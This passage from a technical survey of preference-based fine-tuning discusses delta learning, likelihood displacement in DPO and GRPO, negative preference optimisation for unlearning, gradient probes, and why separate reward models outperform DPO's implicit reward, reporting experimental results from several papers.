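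Geng and colleagues next tried the method on a full training recipe. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, as Pan and colleagues did, and assumed that a larger model's response was better than a smaller one's. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks, with parameter counts in billions (B).

| Source of chosen over rejected responses | Score of chosen source | Score of rejected source | Student after DPO |
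|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | – | – | 63.0 |

Training on the original data, which had responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, worked no better than training on pairs from two small Qwen models. Imitation may explain part of the gain, because the 3B Qwen model is much better at mathematics than the student. The 1.5B Qwen model gives a cleaner test because it scored only 66.2 on GSM8K, against the student's 76.0. The student still improved to 79.8 after learning to prefer the 1.5B model's responses over those of an even smaller model.

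In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned through DPO to prefer its own responses over those of its 3B relative, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the preferences reversed, DPO lowered the average to 63.2, so the improvement was not a general effect of DPO either. SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain from DPO was small, but the model could already produce everything in the chosen responses.

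Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a list of weights θ. Two weaker teachers label the data, and the student learns to prefer the labels of the better teacher, θ_c, over those of the worse one, θ_r. The expected update is in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

A teacher with 70 per cent accuracy would pull a student with 80 per cent accuracy towards the teacher's errors. Subtracting a second teacher with 60 per cent accuracy from the first leaves a direction that points partly towards the correct classifier, because the better teacher is closer to it. The student then improves unless the teachers' errors happen to reinforce its own, which is rare when there are many weights. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs improve the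 student.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, the student in this example can reach at most about 80.2 per cent accuracy, and twice as much training eliminates the gain. Teachers with similar errors are more useful, because the subtraction removes the errors they share. If the cosine similarity between their errors is 0.95, the student can reach about 82.6 per cent. This may be one reason two models from the same family make a good pair.

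### How far task and measure explain the disagreement

Pan and colleagues credit the chosen response, while Geng and colleagues credit the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. Both groups trained the same model with the same algorithm, so the model and algorithm cannot explain the disagreement. Part of the explanation is the size of the quality gap between the two responses. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved as the gap widened, up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. If Pan and colleagues' gaps were all larger than that, widening them further should have made little difference, as they found. But the two groups measured quality on different scales, so this cannot be checked directly.

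Rejected responses mattered a great deal when they were close in quality to the chosen ones. The chosen responses came from the 72B Qwen model and were the strongest available. The student got worse when the rejected responses came from the 32B or 14B model, but improved when they came from smaller models. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student got worse because it was learning to avoid good behaviour, since the 32B and 14B models' responses were also much better than its own.

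The choice of benchmark explains another part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' evidence is strongest on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge picks the response it prefers, and they had selected their best responses with a reward model that also predicts preferences. Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven tests, most of which have checkable answers. On that average, better chosen responses stopped helping much once they were about as good as the student's own. The results still conflict on AlpacaEval 2, where the student scored 36.1 with the small Qwen pairs and 32.8 with the original Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data higher.

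In Geng and colleagues' experiments, SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that students improved by imitating DeepSeek-R1's incorrect solutions. For imitation, the source model's strength relative to the student matters more than how the response is labeled.

Later work mostly supports the distinction between imitation and contrast. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), SFT on a weaker model's chosen responses lowered Qwen3-8B's average question-answering score from 50.7 to 48.5, while preference training on the full pairs raised it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, found that further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but that the same reasoning was useful when paired with much poorer responses. According to *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs from weak models also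 work for reasoning tasks, and stronger chosen responses improve results on unfamiliar tasks because they widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

However, the method is not reliable. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports several tests in which the chosen responses came from Qwen3 models with 4 or 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Average benchmark scores changed by between −1.0 and +1.6 per cent, and one benchmark score fell by more than 5 per cent. A large difference in model size therefore does not guarantee a useful contrast. The two models' responses may differ in length, tone and layout as well as in quality, and DPO trains on all of those differences. Near misses avoid much of this problem because they differ from good responses mainly in the error itself.

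The labels in these experiments came from answer keys, reward models, AI judges or the sizes of the models, not from people choosing between two responses. The differences within human preference pairs may be smaller and less consistent, and these results suggest that the quality of the rejected response matters most in such pairs.

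## Where does the probability taken from rejected responses go?

Most of the probability goes to responses that were already likely under the model, as in the earlier four-response example. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland analysed this squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, because the most likely response then also takes probability from responses that nobody rejected.

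Suppose again that each response has its own free logit, and that a small step pushes down response j. The log probability of any other response i then changes in proportion to

$$\pi_i+\pi_j-\sum_k\pi_k^2.$$

The sum is the average probability the model assigns to the responses it generates. If π_j is close to zero, a response gains probability only if its own probability is above that average. The table shows a step of size 1 against a response with probability 0.001.

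| | Likeliest response | Second | Third | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.0010 |
| After | 0.799 | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.0002 |

The likeliest response gains 0.099, but the rejected response loses less than 0.001. The rest comes from the two responses in the middle.

Rejected responses in a fixed dataset often come from another model and are rare under the policy, so DPO on such data is especially prone to squeezing. Ren and Sutherland address this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This raises π_j, which in the formula makes it easier for other responses to gain, so pushing down the rejected response spreads probability more widely.

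### Why the chosen response can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one, which is the likelihood displacement mentioned earlier. Squeezing alone cannot explain this. In a model with free logits, a DPO step changes the log probability of the chosen response in proportion to 1 − π⁺ + π⁻, where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. This change is always positive, so squeezing can shrink it but cannot reverse it. Displacement must therefore depend on the parameters that responses share in a real network.

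Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced it to the way a language model computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z, and its logit is the inner product of W_z and h. When both responses are single tokens, DPO moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The logit of every token z therefore changes in proportion to

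$$\langle W_z,\;W_+-W_-\rangle.$$

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each token's vector is a single number that measures how affirmative the token is, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards affirmative tokens. The logit of Yes rises by 1, while the logits of No and Never fall by 1 and 2. If the probabilities were 10 per cent for Yes, 85 for No and 5 for Never, they become 46, 53 and 1. The odds of No over Never rise from 17 to 46, which is the kind of change DPO trains for, but Yes gains all the probability that the other two lose. Real training also changes the token vectors, which pushes No back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

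Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and used one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and Yes was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure over Yes, the probability of Sure fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and Maybe, No and Never were among the tokens that gained.

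Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were other spellings of the same word, such as lowercase "yes". Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred here with a single prompt and one-token responses.

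For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well. Write h⁺_k for the hidden state just before the k-th token of the chosen response, and h⁻_k for its counterpart in the rejected one. From a simplified model of training, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^+_k,\;\sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k h^+_k\Big\rVert^2.$$

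The score is high when the two responses produce similar hidden states, in which case training against one also affects the other. It also tends to be high when the rejected response is longer, because nearly all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them.

"Unintentional Unalignment" tested the score by training models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each centred on a different level of CHES. The chosen responses' log probability fell more in sets with higher CHES scores, and it rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. The CHES results complicate the case for using near misses as rejected responses, since such similar pairs can also be the most likely to lower the chosen response's probability.

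### Safety training that made refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using prompts from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. Both models already refused most of these prompts. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent even on the training prompts, with similar drops on new ones.

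The likely cause is that more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals. A separate reward model picked the better refusal, and DPO lowered the probability of the other. As with No and Never, lowering the probability of one refusal made refusals in general less likely, and responses that complied with the request became more likely. The models had generated both responses in every pair, so starting with their own responses did not prevent the damage.

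Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. This filtering tended to pick pairs with one refusal and one compliant response, which is the contrast the training was meant to teach. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than the filtering did.

A preference label doesn't measure how different two responses are. If both are acceptable, sharply lowering the probability of the rejected one can do more harm than good. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually works well for general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign because many similar responses are about equally good. In their safety data, the refusals and the compliant responses were very different, so it mattered much more which of them gained probability.

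### Limiting the downward push

DPO's loss also does little to stop the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses from falling. In the original RLHF objective, the KL penalty covers every possible response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset gives exactly the same DPO loss. That weaker objective does not penalize moving probability to unseen responses.

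The KL penalty adds up terms of the form t log t, where t is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. Each term is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Under the weaker objective, every response in the data ends at no more than 37 per cent of its reference probability if some unseen response has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because the data contain only two responses per prompt. Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1, and report less displacement with performance comparable to DPO's.

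Another remedy limits the reward for suppressing the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, observe that DPO can reduce its loss indefinitely by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces that probability with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x).$$

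The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO. With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half of the reference probability. Once the rejected response is rare, the loss can therefore decrease further only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

The same floor protects the chosen response. If the loss never rises above its starting value, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)}\ge\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x).$$

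With λ at 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half of its probability. For a response of 100 tokens, that is an average fall of 0.7 per cent per token. The proof covers a single preference pair, so other pairs in a real dataset could still lower the response's probability further.

Bounded-DPO's negative gradient also shrinks much sooner than DPO's. The mixture multiplies this negative gradient by λπ_θ/π_mix, the policy's share of the mixture. With λ at 0.5, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the rejected response's log probability has dropped by 3. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, DPO's weight reached that level only after the gap between the two log ratios had grown to 30.

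The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models on instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K), in per cent.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the gains of one to three points are tentative. Still, the results suggest that DPO's benefit does not come from its prolonged suppression of rejected responses, since much weaker suppression worked at least as well.

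### Rejected responses a million times less likely per token

An SFT term keeps the chosen response's probability from falling, but the rejected response's probability still falls. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured both in Qwen3.5-4B, trained with an SFT term and a version of DPO that averages log probabilities over the tokens of each response. The eight training runs used 647 synthetic preference pairs about company filings and differed only in their random seed.

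By the end, the average implicit reward per token, leaving out the factor β, had fallen to −14.2 for rejected responses and was 0.05 for chosen ones. Each token of a rejected response had therefore become, on average, more than a million times less likely. The suppression of rejected responses accounted for at least 96 per cent of the gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses.

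How far the probability of rejected responses falls depends on numerical precision. Yuan trained with the base model's weights compressed to 4 bits. When he loaded the same trained adapters onto the uncompressed model, the rejected responses' implicit reward averaged about −5.9, meaning their probability had fallen by a factor of roughly 400 per token. The probability of the chosen responses still stayed close to its starting value.

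Holding the chosen responses steady did not stop the model from getting worse at other tasks. Accuracy at extracting fields from a filing fell only slightly, from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent, while accuracy at writing tool calls fell from 98.8 to 95.2 per cent. Accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task the preference data did not cover, fell from 93.8 to 63.6 per cent. Some of the lost probability went to labels the model invented, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", which combined the format of the real labels with words from the query. Valid but wrong labels also became more common.

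The extreme suppression of rejected responses doesn't explain the timing of the damage well. More than a quarter of the drop in accuracy on the sorting task had occurred after 20 of the 180 training steps, when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was still small. Between the middle and the end of training, the gap more than doubled, yet accuracy recovered slightly, from 58.7 to 63.6 per cent. The SFT term may itself have harmed the task, which requires a single label, because most of the chosen responses were long analytical answers. Yuan did not run DPO without the SFT term and does not attribute the damage to either the DPO term or the SFT term.

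### The same problem in GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues found a milder form of displacement in mathematics with GRPO, even though GRPO trains on fresh samples (*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, 2025). They sampled eight answers per question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. They then applied one GRPO update per question, starting from the original model each time. For many questions, the right answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

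When the update did not penalise wrong answers, the probability of the right answers usually rose much more. This was partly inevitable, because the right answers that were measured were the same ones the update had just reinforced. For one of the three models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the right answers to some questions gained more probability when the update also penalised the wrong ones.

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were almost right. One such answer reached the correct result but gave it in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, including correct steps that also appear in right answers. As in DPO, the damage is greatest where right and wrong answers have similar hidden states.

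Removing the negative gradient altogether raised the probability of sampled right answers more than GRPO did, but it did not make the model more accurate on new questions. In full training runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with positive examples only, compared with 41.1 per cent with GRPO.

Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers whose hidden states were most similar to those of tokens in right answers. This raised average accuracy over GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points in all five comparisons. Much of the gain comes from small test sets. The 0.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes mostly from one extra problem out of 30 on AIME 2024, and the 2.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-3B comes entirely from AIME and AMC, which together have about 70 problems. The result nevertheless agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that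 a smaller penalty on correct steps inside incorrect responses helped slightly.

### Training a model to forget

In machine unlearning, the aim is to remove private or harmful material, and there may be no chosen response at all. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a common method. It keeps the rejected half of DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=2\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

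Here r̂ is DPO's implicit reward, including the factor β. At the start r̂ is zero, so the multiplier is 1 and the gradient is the same as for the plain downward push. When r̂ reaches −3, the multiplier is below 0.1. The loss cannot fall below zero, so NPO avoids the endless suppression that ruined the unweighted baseline in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

A model can retain a text even after training has made it unlikely. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023), Fabien Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on passwords that appeared only in examples penalising their use. In a training set-up designed to bring out the effect, the model produced the right passwords more often than random guessing. To lower the probability of a particular string, training has to change parameters in a way specific to that string, and the model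 can then reproduce it in another context. Roger's result shows that this leakage is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common in ordinary preference training.

### A probe for the direction of each push

The formulas above describe single steps, and the effect of a single step may not last through thousands of them. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether the negative part of an update points towards the responses that the model eventually gives. They take the final model's responses to a set of new prompts, which they call endpoints, and measure how well an earlier version of the model predicts them:

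$$\mathcal L_{\text{end}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{end}}\mid x')\big].$$

Here x′ is a new prompt and y_end is the final model's response to it. At each saved checkpoint, the score for a training loss ℒ is the inner product of two gradients:

$$\delta(\mathcal L)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{end}}^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L.$$

A positive score means that a small step on ℒ would make the final responses more likely, and a negative score means it would make them less likely. Gradients add up, so an update's score is the sum of the scores of its positive and negative parts. Tracking response probabilities during training could not separate the effects of the two parts. In a check on DPO and PPO runs, the scores matched the actual effects of single gradient steps almost perfectly.

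The table shows the direction of each part relative to the endpoints. Familiar prompts are unused prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for DPO, and unfamiliar prompts come from another helpfulness dataset.

| Training | Positive part | Negative part | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | – | Towards | Towards |
| DPO, familiar prompts | Towards | No clear effect | Towards |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, early | Towards | Away | Towards |
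| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, late | Away | Towards | Towards |
| PPO, unfamiliar prompts | Towards | Away | Near zero, slightly away |
| GRPO, new prompts | Towards | Away | Small and variable |

The NPO runs trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to forget 200 question-and-answer examples. The negative push pointed towards the final model's preferred responses at every checkpoint, although the alignment weakened over time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that negative examples alone can give training a stable target, in line with Zhu and colleagues' results in mathematics. But a positive average score was close to guaranteed, because the target is defined by where the training ended. The final model almost certainly gives its preferred responses a higher probability than the starting model did, and in NPO only the negative push could have caused that change.

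The DPO result is more informative because imitation of the chosen responses competes with negative supervision on the rejected ones. On familiar prompts, imitation had the larger effect. On unfamiliar prompts, which of the two had the larger effect changed during training, in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the role of negative supervision later in training may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. They did not directly compare how well the two methods generalise, so this remains a hypothesis.

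The reversal also appeared in a version of DPO that collected new pairs from the current policy throughout training. Wang and colleagues conclude that fresh data alone does not determine the roles of the two parts. However, they computed the scores at every checkpoint from the same set of pairs, gathered across the run, so most of them did not come from the policy at that checkpoint.

### Do the negative examples in PPO and GRPO encourage exploration?

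In PPO and GRPO, the negative part consistently pointed away from the final responses. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the negative part sustains exploration by keeping the model from settling too early on the responses that are currently most likely. This is plausible and fits the greater variety that Zhu and colleagues saw in negative-only training.

However, with a right-or-wrong reward and fresh samples, the baseline identity implies that both parts should point towards the endpoints or both should point away. The two parts still pointed in opposite directions in two of the three GRPO experiments, on mathematics and on simulated retail service, which used rewards of this kind. The training must have departed from the identity's conditions in some way that caused this opposition.

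The sampling settings may be one cause. In the mathematics run, the model sampled at a low temperature and only from its 20 most likely tokens, so typical responses came up more often than they would under the policy itself. Because the endpoints were the final model's most likely responses, raising the probability of a typical sample would tend to move the model towards them, and lowering it would tend to move the model away, whether or not the answer was right. The identity also fails when GRPO averages over tokens. The retail run sampled at the normal temperature, so the sampling settings are unlikely to explain everything, but that test had only 16 endpoints.

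The score for the whole PPO update is also puzzling. It was slightly negative at the checkpoints, which means the updates measured there made the final responses a little less likely, yet training still arrived at those responses. Differences between the probe and the actual training could explain this. The probe uses plain gradients, whereas the optimiser rescales them and adds momentum, and it samples the run only every few hundred steps.

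The probe is also only a first-order approximation, which ignores how gradients change during a step. Wang and colleagues bound the error for a step of size η on a loss with gradient g by

$$\tfrac12\,H\,\eta^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where H measures how quickly the gradient of the endpoint loss can change. When a score is near zero, as in PPO, an error of this size can reverse its sign. More fundamentally, the probe cannot establish that the endpoints are good responses, that a push away from them leads to better ones, or what would have happened if one part had been missing.

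### Removing and rescheduling the two parts

Wang and colleagues tested whether a push away from the endpoints does harm by removing each part of DPO at the stage when it pointed away. In one test they trained without the negative part early on, and in another they continued from a later DPO checkpoint without the positive part. Both changes lowered the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's responses to the SFT model's. They conclude that each part usefully restrains the other. But they did not remove either part at the stage when it pointed *towards* the endpoints, so these tests don't establish that the direction of the push mattered.

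They then varied the weights of the two parts over time. Their schedule for DPO starts with the positive part alone and gradually shifts to the negative part alone. Standard DPO won 72.1 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model for Qwen3-1.7B and 67.1 per cent for Llama3-8B. Several versions of the schedule won between 83.6 and 87.9 per cent for Qwen and between 69.5 and 77.5 per cent for Llama. The comparison did not correct for response length, which can influence AI judges.

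These gains seem to conflict with the removal test. For Pythia-2.8B, the selected schedule leaves out the negative part for the first 2,500 steps, and the removal test similarly left it out for up to 3,000. Removing it lowered the win rate measured at that stage, but the scheduled run finished ahead of standard DPO. So training apparently does not need to push against rejected responses early, provided that it does so later.

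For PPO and GRPO, Wang and colleagues kept the positive part fixed and varied only the strength of the negative part. Every selected schedule beat its baseline, but some barely changed the training. The schedule chosen for Gemma 4 on tool use never weakened the negative part by more than 0.1 per cent, and the schedule chosen for PPO on Qwen3-1.7B never weakened it by more than 1 per cent. Changes that small are unlikely to have caused a real improvement, and the gains are more plausibly explained by random variation between runs and by choosing the best of several schedules. The evidence for changing the balance during training is much stronger for DPO, where the schedules changed the training substantially and the gains were large.

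## What does a separate reward model add?

In RLHF, a labelled rejected response affects the policy only through the reward model trained on it. Training a reward model on preference pairs and then optimising the policy against it often works better than applying DPO directly to the pairs. This is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and the responses the policy generates add no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe this puzzle and test several explanations for it in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

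### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues begin by proving that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end at the same policy. The reasoning is short. Suppose DPO fits a policy π̂ to the pairs, so that its implicit reward is r̂ = β log(π̂/π_ref). A reward model that chooses from exactly the same set of functions, and minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs, arrives at the same r̂. The formula for RLHF's optimum then gives

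$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

The result holds only if the reward model and DPO can express the same rewards, both stages of training reach their exact optimum, and the policy network can represent the best policy. It does not depend on the number of pairs or on how well they cover the possible responses.

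Real training can violate any of these conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that when the policy network cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO can end up with a worse one. Running DPO on fresh samples does not close the gap.

### The same pairs and optimiser, with different results

Swamy and colleagues then recreated the ideal conditions as closely as they could. They used Pythia models from 2023, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and a standard dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one group of models with DPO on the human pairs. For the other group, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model with one added layer that outputs a score. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the highest-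 and lowest-scoring ones became a new pair for DPO. Both groups used the same optimiser, with the same settings and number of updates.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the number of human pairs changed. Using the reward model for a further round of training on a DPO-trained policy's own summaries also raised that policy's win rate, without any new human labels.

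The table lists five explanations that Swamy and colleagues consider inadequate, and why.

| Possible source of the advantage | Test or objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs | They add no human information |
| DPO does a poor job of keeping the policy near the reference model | Both routes used the same regularisation | The advantage remained |
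| Fresh samples make optimisation easier | Extra prompts nearly tripled the generated training data | Win rate barely rose |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | All the labelled pairs came from one SFT model | The reward model still improved a DPO-trained policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They compared several kinds of reward model | True, but separate reward models were also better on familiar responses |

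The objection to fresh samples is the weakest of these because it concerns only information. Fresh samples could make learning computationally easier without adding information, just as filling in a few digits makes a Sudoku easier to solve even though the printed digits already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues raise this possibility, and their test with extra prompts counts against only one version of it. Their main comparison also changes both the reward model and the source of the responses, so the 10 to 12 points do not measure the contribution of the reward model alone.

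The comparison of reward models is cleaner because it keeps the responses fixed. The separate reward model predicted held-out human choices best. A model whose score was the sum of its token log probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log probabilities, did worse still. The ranking was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

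### Is it easier to judge a response than to write one?

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. If so, a reward model has a fairly simple function to learn. Policy training then considers only the policies that are best under such simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. The 2026 conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that searching this smaller set should need less data.

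For example, suppose a response is three binary digits long and is acceptable if exactly two are 1. A judge only has to count the 1s. A policy that writes the acceptable strings (110, 101 and 011) equally often has to start with 1 two thirds of the time. Its second digit must be 1 half of the time after a 1, and always after a 0. These probabilities depend on how many acceptable endings remain after each possible digit.

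DPO has to learn the policy's version of the problem even though its loss looks like that of a reward model. With β at 1 and a reference model that treats all responses alike, the ideal policy's logit for the next token is, up to a constant,

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{y'\ \text{beginning with}\ y_{\le t}}\exp\big(r(x,y')\big).$$

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a soft Q-function. It adds up the exponentiated rewards of every possible completion, so it can be complicated even when r is simple. A reward and a policy may therefore not be equally easy to learn, even though each can be converted algebraically into the other.

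One difficulty is that reward models are often as large as policies, and so can represent just as many functions. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even when they could represent complicated ones. In their summarisation task, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary almost as well as one the policy's size, and a larger one did no better. This fits the idea that judging summaries is fairly simple.

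Their explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. In one of their two tests of this, the model wrote two-word summaries, so it had almost no sequence of choices to plan. A round of training with the reward model improved the DPO-trained policy's win rate by about one point at most.

The other experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Judging a summary then requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The reward model gave no improvement, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

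The two-word experiment is stronger evidence than the ROUGE-L result. GPT-4o supplied its labels, but the labeller is unlikely to explain the result, because the reward model had still helped with full-length summaries that GPT-4o labelled. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model received the post and the summary but not the reference summary, so it may have judged badly, and a poor reward model would be useless under any of the explanations.

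### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a different account of why DPO's implicit reward judges responses less well. Their explicit reward model scores a whole response from the hidden state h after its last token:

$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle,$$

where u is a list of trained weights. If the hidden states stay fixed, one small training step on a preference pair changes the score of any new response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by an amount proportional to

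$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

The new response's score rises if its hidden state is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the rejected response gets a lower score even if the two share no words.

An implicit reward depends much more on the exact tokens than a separate reward model does. Suppose a model answers Yes with probability 0.5, Sure with 0.4 and No with 0.1, and DPO trains it to prefer Yes to No. With fixed hidden states, a step that raises the logit of Yes by 1 and lowers that of No by 1 leaves the other logits unchanged. To a first approximation, the log probability of every unlabelled token falls by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Sure and Never are both unlabelled, so their log probabilities fall by the same amount, and the model learns nothing about which of them is better.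 Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token responses and fixed hidden states, an implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long training lasts.

With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance on paraphrases. Razin and colleagues trained four models on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement, using four agreeing responses as chosen and four disagreeing ones as rejected. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Training on some wordings of agreement had lowered the implicit reward for other wordings of agreement below the reward for disagreement.

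The difference was smaller on ordinary data. The table gives the average accuracy (%) for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a set of right and wrong solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | From the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
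| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | From the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models generalized better than the implicit reward to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on general chat, the implicit reward was ten points better at evaluating mathematics and code, so a separate reward model is not always better at evaluating unfamiliar responses. Razin and colleagues have no full explanation for this reversal.

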